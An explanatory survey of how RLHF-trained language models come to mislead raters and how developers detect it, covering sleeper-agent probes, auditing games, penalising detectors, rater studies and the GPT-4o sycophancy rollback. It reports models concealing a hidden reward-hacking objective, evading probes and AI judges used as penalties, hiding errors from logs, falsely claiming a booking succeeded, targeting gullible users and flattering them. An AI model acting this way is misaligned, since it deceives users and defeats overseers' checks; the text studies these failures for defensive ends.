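Wen and colleagues compared a planted failure with one that training had produced. They started from the method in MacDiarmid and colleagues' *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). A sleeper agent is a model fine-tuned to behave badly when a trigger appears in the prompt, in this case by writing subtly flawed programs. The probe needed only two training examples, in which the model answers yes or no when asked whether it is a helpful AI. The difference between the model's activations on the two examples gave a direction that separated the sleeper agent's incorrect programs from its correct ones with an AUROC of 99.3%.

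The method did little better than chance on the model that Wen and colleagues had trained with RLHF, in a setup that critics dispute. That was the best result they found after trying to improve the method by replacing the simple direction with a small neural network and searching over layers and training settings.

Planted failures may be easier to find than failures that arise from RLHF. A trigger switches the sleeper agent between two modes of behavior, and a probe can detect the switch without any information about programming. An RLHF-trained model may write correct and incorrect programs with no difference in its activations for a probe to detect. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples also tends to leave a small, readable trace in the activations, whereas preference training uses many kinds of prompts and may spread its effects more widely.

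The PRIME experiment offers some support for the second reason. At step 40, the policy's reasoning described 82% of a fixed set of exploits as correct solutions. By step 200, it described 14% as correct and acknowledged that 74% were wrong. A probe designed to detect knowing misconduct would probably have missed many of the early exploits, because the policy did not yet treat them as misconduct.

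The failed probe doesn't show that all probes would fail on models trained with RLHF. The activations may contain signs of error that this method did not find, and a developer with many expert-labeled answers from the same policy could train a more specific probe. The quality of the labels would limit that probe's accuracy. If raters approved the errors, a probe trained on their verdicts would learn to classify them as acceptable.

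### A hidden objective in an auditing game

Developers can audit a model without knowing what the failure looks like. In an auditing game, one group of researchers gives a model a hidden behavior and another group tries to discover it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) describes a game that Anthropic ran in 2025 with four human teams. The model had learned to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected the behavior.

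The model was first trained on synthetic documents describing 52 reward-model biases, such as favoring answers that recommend films or include unnecessary decimal places. Further training rewarded it for exploiting most of these biases and taught it to hide its objective, so it would give an innocent answer to an ordinary question about its goals.

Two techniques got around this by asking for text that the model wouldn't write as the assistant. In user persona sampling, the auditor has the model write the user's next message. In third-person sampling, the model continues a passage about an assistant that behaves strangely. Information about the biases appeared in 1.2% of user persona samples and 11.4% of third-person samples. At the higher rate, there is about a 91% chance that at least one of 20 samples will contain such information, although the auditor still has to recognize it. The researchers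 also studied the model with a sparse autoencoder trained on the synthetic documents.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) tested AI agents on the same game. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so agents may succeed less often on a new model.

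Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to the agents' success. The searches had an unusual advantage because the training data contained documents describing the biases. A typical RLHF dataset contains only prompts, answers and choices, so an auditor would have to infer a bias from patterns in the choices.

### The open-source replication

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B so that other researchers could study it. They used the same synthetic documents but replaced reinforcement learning with DPO on pairs in which one answer exploited many biases and the other few. They left five biases out of this stage, and the model learned to exploit those more often too. This suggests that it had acquired a general tendency to produce what reward models score highly,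 beyond the specific biases it was trained to exploit.

In a final stage, the researchers trained the target to resist another AI model's attempts to extract a confession. Confessions became very rare, even when the questioner knew the secret or could write the beginning of the target's reply. User persona and third-person sampling, which had both exposed the objective before this stage, also stopped working. This suggests that a technique that exposes a hidden objective can fail after the model is trained further to conceal it.

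A standard sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the synthetic documents gave a more promising result. One of its features activated at the points in an answer where the model exploited a bias, such as by adding a country's population or encouraging the user to vote. It also activated on the synthetic documents about biases. In the original Llama model, the feature responded mainly to technical text, including text about chemistry and machine learning.

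Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues already knew the biases when they examined the features, and they did not run a new auditing game. They say it is unclear whether the feature would have led an uninformed team to the answer. A shared feature is more likely when the model has been trained on documents that link the biases. In an ordinary training run, flattery and padding could develop separately, with no common representation.

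### What helps an auditor

AuditBench tests audit tools on 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, including flattery, deference to mistaken users and a bias against AI regulation. Each model learned its behavior from either example conversations or synthetic documents, and was then trained in one of two ways not to confess it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses about the behavior at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

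| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and user persona sampling, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat and a change to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

Without a second model to write the prompts, text completion and user persona sampling were no better than chat alone. The agents often didn't use them, or used them badly. Extra evidence could also mislead the agents. When the researchers altered activations to encourage honesty, models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agents investigated those faults.

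Success depended heavily on how the behavior was trained into the model. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest group, which had learned from synthetic documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. In the hardest group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues caution that nobody knows which group best resembles future models, and that behaviors that emerge more diffusely may be harder to find than any of theirs.

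The results for flattery and deference are the most relevant to RLHF. Agents reliably found flattery by chatting, because it appeared in ordinary replies. They identified deference to mistaken users in 17 of 64 runs with chat, but in 41 of 64 with the Petri transcripts, which cover longer conversations. All 56 models had a planted behavior, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent would report a problem in a model that has none.

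An agent can also have the right evidence but fail to understand it. In one case, an agent was auditing a model that cheats on tests by hardcoding the answers. The agent saw sparse autoencoder features related to the format of programming problems, but kept asking generic questions about coding. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues also conclude that human auditors can uncover hidden objectives with interpretability tools, while autonomous agents struggle to form a coherent hypothesis from the same evidence.

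A later blind test also included healthy models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor at Anthropic five models, three of which had learned to sabotage the company's work. The auditor classified all five correctly within two hours by reading the most suspicious transcripts from an automated agent. The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts from the other two, but averaging them with thousands of others hid the evidence.

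In Abahana's checkpoints, too, averages hid failures on single prompts. However, the sabotage was much more blatant than a typical RLHF failure, and the saboteurs had no training in concealment. An auditor can recognize a problem more easily in a transcript of a model deleting safety checks than in a slightly too agreeable answer, which the auditor may like for the same reasons the original raters did.

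### Training on a detector's output

Once a developer has a working detector, it is tempting to penalize whatever it flags. If r is the original proxy reward, m the detector's score and λ the strength of the penalty, the policy now trains on

r − λ · m.

The detector has become part of the proxy reward, so the policy can improve its score either by giving up the exploit or by finding a version that the detector misses, and training doesn't distinguish between the two.

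Suppose an exploit adds 1 point to the reward, and the developer subtracts 2 points whenever the detector flags it. If the detector catches 90% of cases, using the exploit lowers the policy's reward by 0.8 points on average. A variant that the detector catches only 10% of the time would raise it by 0.8 points. If 10% of answers contained the original exploit before the penalty, the detector flagged 9% of answers. If the variant later spreads to 40% of answers, the detector flags only 4%, so the alarm rate falls by more than half even though exploitation has quadrupled.

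In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model in three settings where it learned to exploit the reward without prompting, and penalized it using probes or AI judges. In a programming task with simple penalties, the model learned to evade both. Against the probe, it first shifted towards exploits that the probe already tended to miss, and later its activations changed so that the probe gave lower scores to similar text. Against AI judges, it more often added explanations and printed test cases that made the exploit look legitimate.

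A detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would hold up. Simulated detectors that made random errors worked better than real ones of similar accuracy, because random errors give the policy no pattern to exploit. Evasion also partly carried over to judges not used in training, which is consistent with the correlated errors among AI judges described earlier.

When the researchers removed flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them, the policy's activations did not shift to avoid the probe, although the policy could still use exploits that the probe missed. Probes built from examples of the same exploit in the same training run also remained effective, but building them meant repeating the run, which would usually cost too much. More capable judges tended to lose less accuracy. Strong penalties suppressed more exploitation than weak ones but put more pressure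 on the policy to evade the detector.

In one setting, which resembled a familiar failure of RLHF, the reward gave partial credit for agreeing with a patient's incorrect diagnosis, and the policy became sycophantic. A simple probe penalty did not help, but a more sensitive detector, easier training questions and removal of the flagged answers brought sycophancy down to about the level seen without the flawed reward. Wong and colleagues could tell real improvement from evasion because they knew the loophole in each setting and could label every exploit. A developer who sees only that the detector flags fewer answers can't tell whether the model has improved or learned to evade detection.

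The ensemble variance and the distance measure described earlier also become less informative when training penalizes them. A developer who wants to use one detector as a penalty in training can keep another out of the reward, preferably one that uses a different kind of evidence. The developer should also avoid using the reserved detector to filter training data or choose checkpoints, since these uses would make it less reliable, much as they would a held-out set. The developer can use a small set of fresh human labels to check whether the reserved detector still works, provided the raters can recognize the failure.

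## When human raters are misled too

Fresh human labels can check a reward model or a detector only if the raters can recognize a bad answer. If they can't, there is a rater gap, which more ratings of the same kind won't reveal. For example, if raters approve 70% of a model's answers and careful experts would approve 50%, the estimate will be about 20 points too high even with a large sample. Increasing the sample from 100 ratings to 10,000 only reduces the standard error from about 4.6 points to 0.5.

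Measuring the gap requires a second judgment that doesn't share the raters' mistakes. The simplest source is an answer key, and Wen and colleagues used two tasks with answer keys in their human study.

### Approval of answers known to be wrong

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the right answers. The programming task used APPS, where a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. Problems had an average of 34 tests.

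Wen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one fitted to people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and one fitted to general votes from Chatbot Arena, now LMArena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. In a pilot, raters had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The test-based reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between two humans' verdicts.

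The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The researchers had already dropped candidates who were careless or agreed with the model blindly. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

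The main measure was the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters approved. The researchers calculated it only on questions that both models got wrong. Otherwise, a model that had learned to solve the easy questions would be left with errors on the hard ones, and raters would miss a larger share of its errors even if it had not become more persuasive.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
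|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely moved in any of the three settings, and in the first, raters ended up doing worse than chance. Between 71% and 90% of the raters in each setting made more errors on the trained model's answers, so a few gullible raters can't explain the results. The raters hadn't become lazy either, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

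On the reading task, both models invented evidence, but the original model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and some of its arguments switched to a different answer halfway through. The trained model argued consistently and made up quotations and statistics that supported its answer. On the programming task, the trained model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up following it and relied on their tests. One of its wrong programs passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The original model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure made the bug easy to find.

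As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on the answer key and had raters judge their answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and approval of wrong answers rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the models learned to persuade because of flaws in the reward, not because of PPO itself.

### A dispute about the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) question whether the training was ordinary RLHF. They inspected the code and found that the policy for the reading task received only the first few hundred tokens of each story. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story. GPT-4o compared the complete and shortened stories and judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information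 to answer the question.

A policy in this position can do little better than guess, and a reward model that can't check an argument can reward it only for sounding plausible. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. In the programming task, the code cut off about 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

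In their rerun, the proxy reward again rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave the policy and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before it answered. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions and marked which quotations appeared in the story. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, although their training curves show a rise from 36% to 70%.

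In a further run, Chandna and colleagues left the text out again but kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy could not improve, but the newer model or the new instructions must have helped to stop the decline. This conflicts with the critique's claim that the missing information was entirely responsible for the exploitation. The run does not show whether raters would have been misled, because the human study was not repeated. A policy is still failing silently if its accuracy stays flat while raters approve more of its answers. The researchers retested only the reading task with the general reward model, partly because each run occupied eight large GPUs for about three days.

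In a reply, the original researchers say they deliberately designed the flaws in the reward. People with limited time can't check a long source, so a reward model that can't see the source imitates realistic supervision. They add that they never prompted, fine-tuned or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive anyone, and that popular training software often truncates text. They accept that the line between intended and unintended deception is debatable.

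Chandna and colleagues object that the earlier work this design was meant to follow gave judges without the full story other help, such as verified quotations or an opposing debater. They also say the paper never mentions the limited information. An appendix does omit the story from its list of the reward models' inputs, but it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, so a reader could easily assume the list was abbreviated.

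The critique doesn't invalidate the human measurements. Whatever went wrong in training, the raters had the passage and still approved far more of the trained model's wrong answers. But the study can't show how often a well-informed reward model would produce such a policy, or how large the effect would be. The flat accuracy on the reading task is also weak evidence about RLHF, because the policy usually lacked the information it needed. The programming result is stronger evidence, since most of the problem descriptions were complete, but its reward came from two simple tests rather than a model of human preferences. Chandna and colleagues still consider the underlying risk plausible, especially for future models.

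### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even careful, skeptical raters can reward the wrong behavior. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyzes an agent that carries out tasks in a user's terminal while the rater sees only a log file, and describes two failures. In deceptive inflation, the agent earns a higher rating by making the rater overestimate the result, for example by discarding error messages. In overjustification, the agent accepts a worse result to keep the rater from underestimating its work, for example by filling the log with needless detail.

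An example with invented numbers shows how both can arise. An agent tries to install a program and succeeds half the time. A working installation is worth 10 to the user. A failure with an error message is worth 2, because the user can fix it, and a hidden failure is worth 0. The agent has three ways of working:

- With **default logging**, a success leaves a clean log and a failure leaves an error message.
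- With **hidden errors**, the log is clean either way.
- With **verbose logging**, the log proves what happened, but the clutter costs the user 1 point.

The rater can't tell a real success from a hidden failure when the log is clean. If the rater assigns probability q to a hidden failure, the best estimate of a clean log's value is 10 × (1 − q).

| Way of working | True average value | Rating if q = 10% | Rating if q = 60% |
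|---|---|---|---|
| Default logging | 6.0 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Hidden errors | 5.0 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| Verbose logging | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

A trusting rater gives the highest rating to an agent that hides its errors (deceptive inflation), while a suspicious rater prefers one that logs verbosely (overjustification). Default logging is best for the user, but it never gets the highest rating, however trusting or suspicious the rater is. More suspicion lowers the rating of every clean log, including those from honest successes, and the honest agent also has to show its failures.

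In this example, the rater reasons sensibly from the log, so a thousand similar raters would agree with each other. A reward model could predict their ratings perfectly and still train the agent to hide errors. Showing raters whether the program runs would fix the problem, because the ratings would then equal the true values.

### Training on users' own ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues found similar concealment in a simulation. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. The ratings served as the reward, with no reward model in between, so any harm came from a gap between what users approved of and what was good for them.

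In one setting, the assistant tried to book something for the user, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the tool's output and tended to rate the assistant negatively if it mentioned the error. The assistant learned to claim the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, or asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong.

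In another setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When only 2% of the users would reward encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and behaved properly with the rest. It identified the 2% from background descriptions hinting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Real users may give fewer clues, and Williams and colleagues say their simulated feedback is plausible only for certain minorities of users in some settings.

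Targeting of this kind is hard to see in average ratings. A random sample of 100 conversations has an 87% chance of including at least one from a group that makes up 2% of users, but those users gave the harmful answers a thumbs-up. An outsider reading the therapy conversation would probably notice the problem at once, but the false booking would still look fine to them without the tool's output. A developer therefore has to decide who should rate an answer and what that person needs to see.

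### Answers that people like and that may serve them badly

Experiments show that people can approve more of responses that serve their interests less well. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 language models endorse what users have done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and in every case the community had decided that they were. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

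In the first of two experiments, 804 people imagined themselves as the author of such a post and read an AI answer that either supported or criticized them. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The preprint reports these differences between people who had the supportive model and people who had the critical one:

| Measure | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
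|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Willingness to use the model again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

Participants still favored the flattering answers when the conflicts were imagined, which is closer to paid rating because they were judging advice about someone else's life. Asking raters to look out for bias may not help much, because participants described the supportive model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

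The second experiment probably exaggerates the preference for flattery. The critical model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from dislike of a relentless critic. A balanced adviser might have done better. It is also unclear who was at fault in the real conflicts, and being less willing to apologize is harmful only when an apology is due. The first experiment has a firmer basis because it used Reddit verdicts.

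Cheng and colleagues collected the ratings and intentions straight after the reading or conversation, so they can't show how many participants would have rejected the advice later. Their results are good evidence that training on immediate approval encourages flattery, but they don't measure the size of the rater gap.

### Mixing in tasks with known answers

A developer can repeat the central measurement of the Wen study by adding questions with an answer key to the normal rating queue. If c is the share of answers that are correct, h the share of correct answers that raters approve and f the share of wrong answers they approve, then

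overall approval = c · h + (1 − c) · f.

Say half of a model's answers are correct (c = 50%), and raters approve 80% of the correct answers (h) and 40% of the wrong ones (f), for an overall approval rate of 60%. Approval rises to 70% if the share of correct answers grows to 75%, or if accuracy stays the same but raters start approving 60% of the wrong answers. Ordinary ratings can't distinguish these two runs, but checking the answers against an answer key can.

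Detecting a large effect takes few ratings. A developer needs about 65 wrong answers from each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in f from 41% to 65%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes about 1,400 from each.

The wrong answers used to test raters have to come from the policy being tested. Rating companies often include questions with obviously bad answers to check that raters are paying attention, but a rater can pass all of these and still approve the policy's most persuasive mistakes. Comparisons between checkpoints should use questions that both checkpoints got wrong, as in the Wen study. The test items should also look like the rest of the queue so that raters don't take extra care over them.

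The test also needs questions with known correct answers, so it suits reading, mathematics, programming and factual questions better than personal advice. If raters approve more wrong programs, a developer has good reason to distrust their other ratings too. But finding no such increase doesn't rule out flattery in conversations about relationships. The results also become unreliable if the model is trained on the test questions. One advantage is that the test doesn't need access to the model's activations, where the probe that Wen and colleagues tried found almost nothing.

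### More time, more expertise or a fuller record

Where there is no answer key, a developer can send a random sample of the rated pairs to people who have more time or know the subject better. The earlier method for correcting an AI judge with human labels also works here, with ordinary raters in place of the judge. Suppose ordinary raters prefer a new checkpoint to the starting model in 60% of 5,000 pairs. On another 300 pairs, ordinary raters prefer it in 61% and experts in 48%. The estimated expert win rate is 60% + (48% − 61%) = 47%, so the new checkpoint is probably no better than the starting model. If experts and ordinary raters disagree on 35% of the 300 pairs, the standard error of the 13-point difference is about 3.3 points.

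The sample sent to experts needs to include answers that ordinary raters felt sure about. In the reading task, Wen and colleagues found that raters more often approved wrong answers with full confidence after RLHF. Experts would never see those answers if they were sent only the doubtful cases.

What the experts need depends on why the ordinary raters went wrong. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes roughly 15 minutes to read, five times the limit in the reading task, so more time would probably have helped there. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the raters' ability, so their study doesn't show how much it would have helped. In the installation example, a rater couldn't tell from the clean log whether the program works, however long they spent reading it. To catch the false bookings, raters likewise need to see the tool's output, which takes less effort to provide than an expert.

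Experts may also disagree with ordinary raters because they have different tastes. A doctor might prefer a technical answer that most patients would find useless. The developer can check whether a rating was a mistake by showing the original raters what the expert noticed and asking them to choose again. If they change their minds after learning that a quotation is invented, the first rating was a mistake by their own standards, but it wasn't a mistake if they understand the doctor's point and still want the plainer answer. Some raters will change their answers only because an expert disagrees with them, so the developer should also include false objections and see how often raters accept them.

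### Asking again after the consequences

Some bad answers look good until the user acts on them. A traveler whose assistant falsely says a flight is booked may rate the assistant highly at the time and poorly after reaching the airport. A developer can collect both ratings and compare how they change across checkpoints. If immediate approval rises during training while later approval falls, the policy is probably learning to please people when they first rate it.

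The second rating has to come late enough for the harm to appear. Williams and colleagues built a setting in which users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and kept talking to the chatbot after deciding. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and then tended to rate the chatbot's answers more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. A second rating the next day would have made the advice look even better.

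People who had a bad experience may also be less likely to answer a later survey. Suppose 30% of bookings failed, and 95% of users with a real booking are satisfied but none of the others are. True satisfaction is about 67%. If 60% of the users with real bookings answer the survey but only 20% of the others do, satisfaction among respondents will be 83%. Checking a random sample of bookings directly would avoid this problem.

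Later ratings also depend partly on luck, since good investment advice can lose money and a reckless tip can pay off. Randomly assigning users to two checkpoints evens out the luck on average, but the comparison still needs more users because of it. The method suits bookings, repairs and purchases, where the outcome arrives within days and clearly results from the answer, but it is much harder to use for advice about a career or a marriage.

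Before raters judge a response, developers can tell them what happened as a result or simulate the likely consequences. This is easy with a booking system, because the record shows whether a reservation exists. For a personal conflict, someone has to predict how the other person will react. If a language model makes that prediction and tends to side with the user, the simulated outcome may make a flattering response look good.

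### Raters aided by AI critiques

A second AI model can help raters by pointing out possible errors, writing tests, breaking a task into smaller parts or arguing against the answer. In the programming study, for example, one of the trained model's wrong programs passed four of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The program would have passed all of four tests drawn at random from the benchmark only about 0.5% of the time (0.268⁴). The rater's tests were evidently much easier than the benchmark's, so a second model that suggested large inputs and unusual cases would probably have exposed the bug.

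Mechanical checks can catch some kinds of invented evidence. Chandna and colleagues labeled each quotation by whether it matched the story word for word. The labels expose invented quotations, but not real ones that the model has taken out of context. The experiment changed several things at once and used no human raters, so it doesn't show how much the labels helped.

Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of AI assistance don't test it on subtle, misleading errors, and name a 2022 study of model-written critiques by Saunders and colleagues as an exception. An assistant that finds ordinary bugs may not find the ones that remain after a model is trained for human approval. It may also share the policy's blind spots, as AI judges often do, or persuade raters to abandon correct verdicts.

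A developer can measure this by giving the assistant to a random half of the raters while they judge answers already known to be right or wrong. Approval of correct answers matters as much as approval of wrong ones. If unaided raters approve 80% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones, while aided raters approve 55% and 40%, the assistant has reduced false approvals by 25 points. But the difference between the two rates is still 15 points, so raters have become more suspicious without getting much better at telling right from wrong. Their suspicion could also train a policy to prove its work needlessly, as in the verbose logging example.

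Williams and colleagues instead used AI judges to remove problematic conversations from the training data. This reduced the harmful behavior in some settings, but in others the policy learned subtler forms of manipulation. Like any reserved detector, a critic that measures the rater gap should stay out of training, and developers should retest it on each new policy's mistakes.

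## Checks before and after release

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o went through every check the company then ran before a release, but OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started. Just after the withdrawal, the company described what happened in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer post from OpenAI, explains the training and the release decision in more detail.

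### The GPT-4o update

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts rolling out the update in ChatGPT |
| Friday, April 25 | The rollout is complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving, and late that night changes its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
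| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes the longer account |

OpenAI restored the previous ChatGPT model for free users first and for paying users later on April 29, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals. The April update added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and also included memory changes and fresher data. OpenAI tentatively believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

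Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. To see how this can happen, take an invented example in which the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.6 points above a flattering one, and each of two changes reduces that lead by 0.4. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.2, so training still favors it, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2. A test could reveal the problem only if it measured flattery in the combined model.

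Neither account includes an experiment that removes the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) conclude more firmly that the company had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had used thumbs data this way before. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Willison (2025) was surprised that it apparently had not, but the company's first post describes such feedback as a regular part of training.

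### What each check showed

| Check | What it covered | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions, according to the Times |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Favorable |
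| Expert spot checks | Experienced staff talking with the model | Some felt that it was slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | None in the release process | No result |

OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance but had not made any of that work part of its release process. The model's numbers were good but some testers were uneasy, and OpenAI launched it because the users who had tried it liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision. Willison thinks its biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the experts.

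The sources differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss this version's sycophancy. One team member found the model too eager to validate the user and keep the conversation going. If that is right, the team had identified the failure, and OpenAI could have checked their suspicion before the launch with a few hundred scripted prompts.

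Spot checks are easy to overrule because they produce impressions from a handful of people. A developer can make them more persuasive by having testers compare the old and new models without knowing which is which, and write down their objections before the A/B results arrive. If nine out of ten testers prefer the old model, chance would produce a split at least that lopsided only about 2% of the time. Colleagues who learned to judge responses from the same guidelines are not fully independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

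### Why the A/B test missed it and the public did not

An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old or the new model and compares the results. Because assignment is random, a clear difference in approval is due to the model. But people can approve of flattery that serves them badly, so higher approval may come from more flattering answers rather than more useful ones.

As with paid raters, collecting more ratings can't show which explanation is correct. The April update had also trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test partly measured what the model had just learned to maximize.

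Measuring what users do doesn't necessarily reveal flattery. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the new version, but people may return to a chatbot because it is useful or because it flatters them. A better test would still assign users at random, but would measure flattery by having other people grade a random sample of answers from both groups.

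Complaints began almost immediately after the launch. In the test, users had rated answers to their own questions. Now people could see the model praising others, and some tried to provoke it. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. The number of users also mattered. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so if one in 100,000 had complained, OpenAI would have received 5,000 complaints. At the same rate, a test with 10,000 people would most likely have produced none.

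Live use was much less effective at exposing the previous version. OpenAI went back to a model from late March, but Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which suggests that this model was too. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to go back further and lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. In March, Altman and other leaders had already received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. The public noticed an abrupt change within days, but a version that was already too flattering remained the default. A rollback restores the previous model, which may have a milder form of the same fault.

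### How researchers test for sycophancy

**Opposite opinions.** The tester asks the same question twice, changing only the opinion that the user expresses. On a question with two options, let a be the share of answers that choose option X when the user favors X, and b the share that choose X when the user favors the other option. The user's opinion shifts the answers by a − b. If both versions appear equally often, the share of answers that match the user's opinion is

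m = (a + 1 − b) / 2, so a − b = 2m − 1.

A model that ignores the user's opinion matches it 50% of the time. A match rate of 90% means the opinion moves the answers by 80 percentage points.

The shift can be subtler in free text. In an informal trial for TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and it replied "I agree with part of that". When she claimed the opposite in a new conversation, it began "Broadly, yes". ChatGPT then qualified both answers, so a test that records only agreement or disagreement might miss the difference.

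A model is sometimes right to agree with a user. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) scores answers to 4,950 opinion prompts by agreement alone, so agreeing with a well-informed user counts the same as agreeing with a mistaken one. SycoDrift, a test described in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), includes annotations of each user claim's validity, stakes and openness, which help the grader distinguish appropriate agreement from agreement with a claim that needed correcting.

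**Pushback on correct answers.** The model answers a question correctly, the user objects without offering real evidence, and the tester records whether the model changes its answer. SycEval, a widely used version, has four levels of objection, from plain disagreement to a made-up citation. It counts regressive changes (right to wrong) separately from progressive ones (wrong to right). Developers need both rates, because a model that never changed its answers would have a regressive rate of zero but would also ignore valid corrections.

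To exclude lucky guesses, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts only questions that the model still answers correctly when the options are swapped. Longer tests, such as one in *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), count the turns of pressure before the model first changes its position and how often it switches afterwards.

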